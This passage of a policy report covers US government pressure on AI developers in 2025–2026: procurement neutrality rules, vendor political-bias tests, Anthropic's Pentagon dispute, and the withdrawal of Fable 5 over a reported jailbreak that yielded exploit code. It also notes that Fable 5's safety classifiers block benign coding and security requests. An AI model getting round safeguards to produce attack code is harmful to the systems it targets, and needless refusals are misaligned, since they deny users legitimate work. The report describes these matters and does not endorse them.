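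The order formally defines an agency, an agency head, a language model and a national security system, but not "truthful", "partisan" or "dogma". Its preamble describes DEI broadly enough to include not only distorting facts about race or sex but also incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a user asks why black Americans have less wealth on average than white Americans, an accurate survey of the research would mention work on discrimination. The order doesn't make clear whether an official could treat that answer as dogma.

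The preamble lists several failures, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Google's Gemini produced such pictures in February 2024, and Google suspended the feature within days, well before any purchasing rule existed.

The order binds executive departments, the armed forces, independent agencies and companies wholly owned by the federal government. It applies to developers only through their contracts. Trump wrote that the federal government should be reluctant to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

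Each new contract must require the model to comply. If the agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to correct a problem within a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service. Vendors can meet part of the second principle through disclosure, for example by showing the agency the system prompt. On a literal reading, a developer could keep some ideological judgments if it published the instructions that produce them, although the ban on manipulating answers in favour of a dogma would still apply.

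### What agencies must ask vendors

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, 120 days to write guidance. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued it on 11 December, three weeks late. For every language model they buy, agencies must request at least four things:

- the developer's acceptable use policy
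- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test results
- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles

An agency can ask the vendor for more information if the planned use calls for it, as with a chatbot that answers the public. This can include system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Agencies can also ask about training done abroad and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. A vendor offering a model adapted to China's content rules might therefore have to disclose the adaptation.

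Vought told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, and to make compliance with the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The guidance exempts national security systems and models under free open-source licences, though it encourages agencies to check both. It expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

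Unlike China's approval tests, the guidance has no pass mark or list of forbidden subjects. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Her criticism accurately describes the December text, because an agency could meet the minimum requirements without testing any answers.

### The contract clauses of 2026

Agencies then had to turn these principles into contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, contains one of the most demanding clauses. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, a model's answers must not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor has to test for bias and correct any bias the government finds, at its own expense. If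 it fails, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions of the system or terminate the contract. The letter excludes the management contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

This definition of neutrality can conflict with truth-seeking. If an official asks whether human activity is warming the climate, a truthful answer is yes, which disadvantages the opposing view. The clause does not specify which principle should take priority.

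The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, took three attempts to write its AI clause. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), barred a system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies" but did not require the vendor to retrain the model to comply. GSA dropped that term in June, but Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that the June draft was stricter on neutrality than the March one. The final text, which Will (2026) describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, is less strict than either draft.

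| | March draft | June draft | Final clause, mandatory from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts to ensure" compliance with the two principles | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Ideological content | Bans favouring dogmas, with DEI as the example | Bans favouring "ideological dogma" in general | No ban on embedding ideological judgments |
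| Government tests | At any time; methods can stay secret | At any time; methods disclosed if used against the contractor | Can cover "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Cost of removing the model after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contracting officer sets a cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Industry lobbying probably contributed to the change. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had called the draft hard to implement because language models give probabilistic answers, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). The alliance proposed a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts", close to the wording GSA adopted. The final duty is softer than the order, under which contracts must require compliance.

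The clause still gives officials considerable discretion. They can suspend use of a model at any time and require contractors to hand over documentation on the two principles. When the clause applies, it also overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The Pentagon followed on 20 October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon's memo makes compliance mandatory and provides templates that each part of the military can adapt.

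No agency is known to have ended a contract or withheld payment because a model was politically biased. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 concerned permitted uses of Claude, not Claude's political answers. The contract terms count as a binding rule under the grades of evidence used for the other cases, but nobody has documented an instruction under those terms to change a particular answer.

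### How the rules can reach a public model

Suppose an agency tests a chatbot and finds that it readily drafts a speech in favour of a carbon tax but fills a speech against one with warnings. The developer could correct this in three ways.

The cheapest fix is to add a line to the system prompt of the government's version telling the model to treat both requests alike, which wouldn't affect other customers. Vought lists customisable system instructions among the controls an agency may ask about, and the Department of Energy accepts "model or configuration adjustments" as a remedy. GSA's March draft also provided for testing the system as configured for government users, so a contractor could have passed the test by improving the prompt.

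A more thorough option is to give a copy of the model extra post-training and sell that copy only to the government. The rules allow this too, but it is expensive because the developer would have to repeat the work for each new model, and the GSA's March draft would have barred it from selling the customised version to anyone else. Anthropic showed that a government version is feasible when it announced Claude Gov models for national security agencies in June 2025, before the order. However, the changes it described concerned classified material and intelligence work, not political balance.

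The developer could instead retrain the model it sells to everyone. No federal rule requires this, but some of the wording seems to cover training. The order covers how a model is "developed", and the final GSA clause requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" it. The contractor must also notify the government within seven days of a change that materially increases bias. A company with one model for all its customers would therefore have to consider the government's reaction whenever it updated the public product.

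OpenAI and Anthropic describe changes to their general models in their published work on political bias. Neither has announced a politically distinct version for civilian agencies, so federal employees and the public seem to use models with much the same political training.

Many federal contractors have fewer options because they resell another company's model. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its software platform, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold such a provider responsible for models it does not control, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. A contractors' association said such firms generally could not "guarantee model neutrality". They can add a prompt or a filter, but only the developer can retrain a closed model. In December, Vought acknowledged that what an agency can learn or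 change about a model depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

### The political-bias tests of OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. It worded the question on each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and had another model grade the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political slant
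- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- declining to engage without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed more bias on emotionally charged ones, and strongly liberal wording produced more bias than strongly conservative wording. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias, a share that is low partly because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics.

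Anthropic followed in November with a test of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same thing from opposite sides, such as one essay on why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better and another on why the Republican approach is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides evenly in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of the time and mentioned opposing arguments 46% of the time, compared with 3% and 28% for Sonnet 4.5.

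Both companies chose the questions and defined a good answer, and Anthropic used one of the models under test as its main grader. Equal treatment is also only one meaning of neutrality, since a model that writes two equally good essays may still lean to one side when a user asks an open question. A Washington Post analysis, as summarised by 商傳媒, found that GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time and both sides 47%, and never gave only the right-leaning view.

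The order may not have prompted the companies' tests, although they appeared 11 and 16 weeks after Trump signed it. Both companies sell to the government and could expect agencies to ask for such results, but neither presented its test as a response to the order, and both had worked on the problem for years. OpenAI said in February 2023 that it instructed human reviewers not to favour any political group. Anthropic has trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, partly by rewarding answers that would not identify it as liberal or conservative. Meta also said in April 2025, before the order, that it was trying to correct a left-leaning bias in Llama.

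The release dates are stronger evidence, and they make it unlikely that the order caused most of the improvement the companies reported. OpenAI's 30% improvement came with GPT-5, which it released 15 days after the order, so most of the training must have come earlier. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 within two weeks of the order and Sonnet 4.5 about two months after it, and the two models' scores for even treatment differ by one percentage point. The dates don't rule out that the companies were responding to Trump's election, or that the order affected when they published.

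Anthropic may also have had some influence on the government's guidance to agencies. Four weeks after Anthropic published its paired requests, Vought gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias test that agencies could ask about. But Anthropic did not invent the method, so this may be a coincidence.

### Can a buyer demand neutrality?

Critics object that the government is deciding what counts as neutral and using its purchasing power to impose that view on private speech. In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other groups asked GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles (EPIC, 2026). *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported reactions from some of these groups after GSA published the final clause. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological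 content" meant. She feared that officials could label content ideological and refuse to work with the company for that reason. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political abuse, though an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

This objection has some force. The order's rule against partisan answers names DEI as a dogma but no conservative equivalent, so vendors can infer which answers the administration is likely to complain about. GSA dropped the reference to DEI in June, but the order still contains it.

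Defenders of the rules reply that any buyer may specify what it buys. They argue that a ministry ordering a textbook can reject one that promotes a party, and that a government misuses public money if it spends it on a chatbot that favours one side. The developer can supply a separate version, or decline the contract and keep selling its usual model to other customers.

The dispute depends on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits what the government may demand in exchange for money. The main distinction comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), where the Supreme Court held that the government may define the programme it pays for, but may not use the money to regulate speech "outside the contours of the program itself". The court therefore struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving funds to fight AIDS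 adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it had let the government bar abortion counselling within a family planning programme it funded, because clinics remained free to offer the counselling separately.

A system prompt used only in federal offices falls on the permitted side of this line, and a government version of the model probably does too. The critics' case would be much stronger if an agency demanded changes to the public model, or rejected a compliant government version because of the public model's answers. The case of a small developer that cannot afford two versions is harder. It could legally refuse the contract, but it might instead retrain its only model, and a court would have to decide whether the government had compelled that change or merely made it profitable. Courts have also not settled how far a chatbot's answers count as its developer's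 own speech.

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government generally may not end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking on public issues. An agency could therefore drop a model that fails a genuine accuracy test, but could not use the test as a pretext to punish the company for publicly criticizing the administration. A pretext would be easier to detect if officials disclosed their benchmarks in advance, but the March and June drafts did not require this.

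## Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business in 2026 because it would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Three months later, the Commerce Department raised the opposite concern. It forced the company to withdraw its two newest models because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards.

### The Pentagon's demand

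The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions in its contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), quoting a later court opinion, describes them as bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Anthropic maintained that Claude was not ready for safe use in either, according to a federal court in California's summary in *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

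In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The two positions differ wherever the law permits something that Anthropic's contract forbids. If the law allowed an agency to buy the location records of millions of Americans from data brokers, Hegseth's term would let the agency use Claude to search those records for patterns, while Anthropic's would not. The argument for Hegseth's term is that Congress and the courts should decide what the military may do, rather than a private supplier. The argument for Anthropic's is that the supplier knows its product's faults best, and that many surveillance laws were written before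 software could read everything an agency collects.

### Which kind of restriction was in dispute

A developer can restrict a model's use in three ways, and the disagreement with the Pentagon was mainly about the first. The table shows the effect each restriction would have if an officer asked Claude to choose targets for a weapon that fires without human approval.

| Restriction | Where it applies | Effect on the officer's request | Part of the dispute? |
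|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | One customer's agreement | Claude may answer, but the department has broken its contract | Yes |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general rules for its customers | Claude may answer, but Anthropic can act against the customer | Only indirectly, because the contract already set special terms |
| Trained refusal | The model itself | Claude declines, whatever the contract permits | Hegseth's contract demand did not cover it |

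If Anthropic had signed the new term, Claude would have given the same answers the next day. This might have led to a second dispute, because the department would have had permission for tasks that Claude still declined.

Hegseth demanded a contract clause, and the court opinion that Bot Mutiny quotes refers to contractual prohibitions. Some accounts are less clear. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says Anthropic's complaint alleges retaliation for refusing to remove "safety limitations from Claude", which sounds like a demand to retrain the model.

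### The supply-chain designation

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a "supply-chain risk". Three days later, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that both men had issued their orders on social media and that neither had cited a legal authority.

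Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and prohibited other contractors from subcontracting to the company. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls the designation the first of its kind for an American company.

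A designation does more damage than a decision not to buy because it also limits what other companies can buy. A firm that builds software for the military may have to stop using Claude in that work, even if it has no complaint about the model. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic's lawyer argued at a hearing in May that a government dissatisfied with the model could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

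Anthropic also pointed out that the department called Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. This is awkward for the government but not decisive, since replacing software in military systems takes time even when the danger is real.

On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which extended the Pentagon's position to all national security suppliers. It orders agencies to terminate contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, Breaking Defense reported. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the test for termination as a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. The memorandum still allows a waiver for Anthropic's Mythos model, which the National Security Agency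 was using.

Another provision comes closer to controlling the model itself. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, a company needs the government's approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on. A developer that discovered its model was helping with something the developer considered dangerous would need permission before retraining the military's copy to refuse. There is no public example of the government withholding that permission.

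### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The article does not give the contract's terms. OpenAI probably accepted some version of "any lawful use", since Hegseth had already told officials to include that phrase in AI contracts. But the contract could also contain other safeguards, so the date alone is poor evidence of how much OpenAI conceded.

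In March, a group of employees at Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) identifies the laws as section 3252 of the armed forces laws and section 4713 of the public contracts laws. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person". Section 4713 is therefore easier to apply to an American supplier in a dispute with the government.

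The California court heard the challenge under section 3252 and suspended that designation on 26 March. In August it found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The case over the section 4713 designation went directly to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". In September the government told the court that Anthropic's win in California was irrelevant because the two designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn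 risk designation* (2026)).

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by the statute. Katsas wrote that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology and had violated neither the statute nor the Constitution.

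According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In a post on a conservative legal blog, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) says the central point is that the Pentagon is free not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

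The argument is stronger for a language model than for most equipment, because an AI developer can change a model after delivery more easily than a truck maker can change how a truck drives. The developer can retrain the model and, if it runs the service, change the system prompt or add a filter. The customer may not notice until the model declines a request it used to accept. A developer that objects to certain military uses might have a motive to make such changes.

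But every AI developer can influence its models in this way. If that ability is a security risk, OpenAI and Google pose one too, and Anthropic differed mainly in having openly disagreed with the department about acceptable uses. A developer that wants military contracts might decide to keep such objections to itself. In its 13 October petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic similarly warned that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The company also argued that he had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires.

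Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent concerned the same weak point, whether Anthropic meets the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The difference between the two statutes may explain why one designation met its legal definition and the other did not, but it cannot fully explain the courts' disagreement about the Constitution. The California court saw the government's response to Anthropic's refusal as punishment for speech, while the majority in Washington saw it as a lawful judgement about security.

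The September ruling stands until the full court acts on the petition, which was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

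None of these accounts describes a change in Claude's answers. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic hard to permit more uses, and Anthropic kept its two prohibitions and gave up the contracts. Hegseth's demand is a documented instruction, but it concerned a contract.

### A voluntary framework for new models

The second dispute began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. The order directed a group of agencies led by the NSA to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The agencies had until 1 August (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

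Participation was to be voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two such models under a different law.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

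Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It prohibited the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

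The government's stated reason was national security, in particular the fear that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards with unusual prompts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had induced Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anonymous sources also mentioned a fear that a group linked to China might gain access to Mythos's abilities through a jailbreak, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats that motive as unconfirmed.

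Anthropic considered the finding minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop anyone from repeating what the Amazon researchers had done.

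Relations were already poor. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Amodei had resisted several of the administration's demands, including, according to Politico, requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The Pentagon dispute was in court at the same time. Retaliation is therefore a possible motive for the export controls, but there was also a real report of a jailbreak, and the government lifted the controls quickly after Anthropic addressed it.

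### Was using the model an export?

The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

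Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably count as an export. A customer who queries the model never receives the weights or the source code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

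Commerce could reply that access reveals the technology indirectly, because a rival can collect huge numbers of answers and train its own model on them. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules exclude software in the form that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June.

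### What Anthropic changed before the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

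According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The company's own list of commitments goes further:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded access to both the models and their safeguards before release.
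- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards.
- It will supply staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic also worked with the government to add a new classifier to Fable 5's safeguards. The classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks risky ones. The company says it stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

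The new classifier also flags more harmless requests, so it interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block some probably benign requests, such as a programmer's request to find security flaws in code, so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. The new classifier may add little security against this particular technique, because other models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, although Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards.

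This is the clearest case so far of a government action followed by a change in what a model's users can get. There is a written order, a date and a description of the new behaviour from the developer. The evidence connecting the order to the change is still incomplete. Lutnick's letter restricted access but did not require a classifier, and the 99% figure comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, which makes it harder to tell how much the change affected the decision.

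The change was to software around the model. Anthropic does not say it retrained Fable 5, so the model's underlying refusals may be unchanged. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. This could suggest that the government influenced the model's political values, but the documented changes concern hacking, and the pressure was for more restrictions.

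### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this process to become the long-term default, but thought cooperating was the best route to wider access. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

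Neither account describes any change to GPT-5.6's answers or refusals. The government influenced who could use the model and when. OpenAI may also have adjusted the safeguards during those twelve days, but it announced the limited release as a restriction on access.

### A licensing system in practice?

Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the US now has a de facto licensing system for powerful AI models. He had made the same argument in August for the Center for American Progress, where he is a vice president. In his view, no single step created a licence, but the administration now decides what standards these models must meet, who receives them early and when the public can have them. He argues that after the export controls on Anthropic, a developer that receives a "voluntary" request has to consider what might happen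 if it refuses.

Commentators with different politics reached the same conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as creating a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and said the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved that description right.

The administration replies that the framework is voluntary. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that officials present it as balancing American leadership in AI with growing worries about cybersecurity. They can also point out that the order explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open models. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass separately defended the action against Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026)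 that the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

Conner's description is almost literally true of the 18 days of export controls, when Anthropic needed a licence to give its models to foreign nationals. There is less evidence that every powerful American model now needs permission. The main example is GPT-5.6, and OpenAI may have had reasons besides fear of export controls to cooperate with the government, which was also its customer. Still, if OpenAI had expected officials to accept a refusal, it would have had little reason to abandon its planned launch.

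Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without existing statutory authority or a new law. That supports the government's claim that the framework imposes no legal duty. It also suggests why officials might prefer requests to orders, since when a developer complies with a request, there is no order for a court to strike down.

Much of the disagreement is about procedure. Conner accepts that a president may need to block a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block dangerous models, under a transparent process set by statute. It says that applying the standard used against Fable 5 to the whole industry would halt almost every new release, because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks.

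The framework's effects are hard to judge because it is secret. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish it, and cites a source who said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Axios also found that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce a request for information about the framework, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

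Chinese developers can read the standard they will use to test their chatbots, including the political questions a chatbot must refuse, whereas the framework American developers face is not public. Everything reported about the American framework concerns security, but Conner worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. Officials have the leverage to do so, because a delay of even a few weeks can be very expensive for a developer, but there is no public evidence that anyone has made such a demand.

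## Proposals for US government stakes in AI companies

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards under government pressure in June 2026, although the government owned no part of the company. That month, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each suggested that the public should own a share of the leading AI developers, and by early July OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a 5% stake. No such stake exists yet. The terms of a stake would determine how much say officials had over a model's refusals, as two earlier deals in other industries show.

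### The stakes in US Steel and Intel

In June 2025 Trump allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy US Steel in exchange for a golden share for the US government. Under the terms the companies announced, US Steel needs the consent of the president or his designee to change its name, move its headquarters, cut the investment it has promised, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants. The government can also appoint one director. Later that year the administration used the golden share to block the company's plan to stop production at an old plant in Illinois, according to *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, from the libertarian Cato Institute. There is no comparable record of anyone using a veto under China's 1% stakes in internet companies.

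The Intel deal of August 2025 gave the government far more shares but less control. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the government bought 433 million shares for $8.9 billion, becoming the chipmaker's largest shareholder with 9.9%. Much of the money came from grants that Intel was already due to receive under a 2022 law. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with the board on most matters.

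About two-thirds of the Intel shares went to the Commerce Department when the deal closed, and the rest will follow as Intel meets targets under a Pentagon chip programme, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). The government gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the resulting profits. The deal thus replaced some enforceable conditions with shares that the government had promised, with some exceptions, to vote as the board wished.

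The government's stake in Intel has still affected how officials behave. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a July 2026 podcast with Patterson and Mallaby, cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. He was using the government's influence over other companies to help the one it partly owned.

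The US government had stakes in 12 private firms in February 2026, according to Lincicome's *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (2026), and in 40 companies by mid-November, according to Klaassen. Most are in fields such as chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy. No single law authorises all the stakes, and the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel stake argue that Congress had to approve it. The Senate's defence bill would create an account for more such purchases, of up to $500 million each, according to Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026).

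### Four proposals for AI companies

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. The fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The Decoder noted that the paper did not explain how to finance the fund. OpenAI called its ideas exploratory and has since awarded grants to 14 outside policy projects, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*.

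On 5 June Trump described to reporters a concept in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies", but he gave no percentage. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year, and that OpenAI would donate the shares.

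The 5% figure emerged on 2 July in a Financial Times report, which The Irish Times also published as *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). The report described the talks as early. Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% too, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. At the time, OpenAI was still waiting for the government to agree to a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Nobody has shown that the proposal was connected to the launch, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to want good relations with officials that week.

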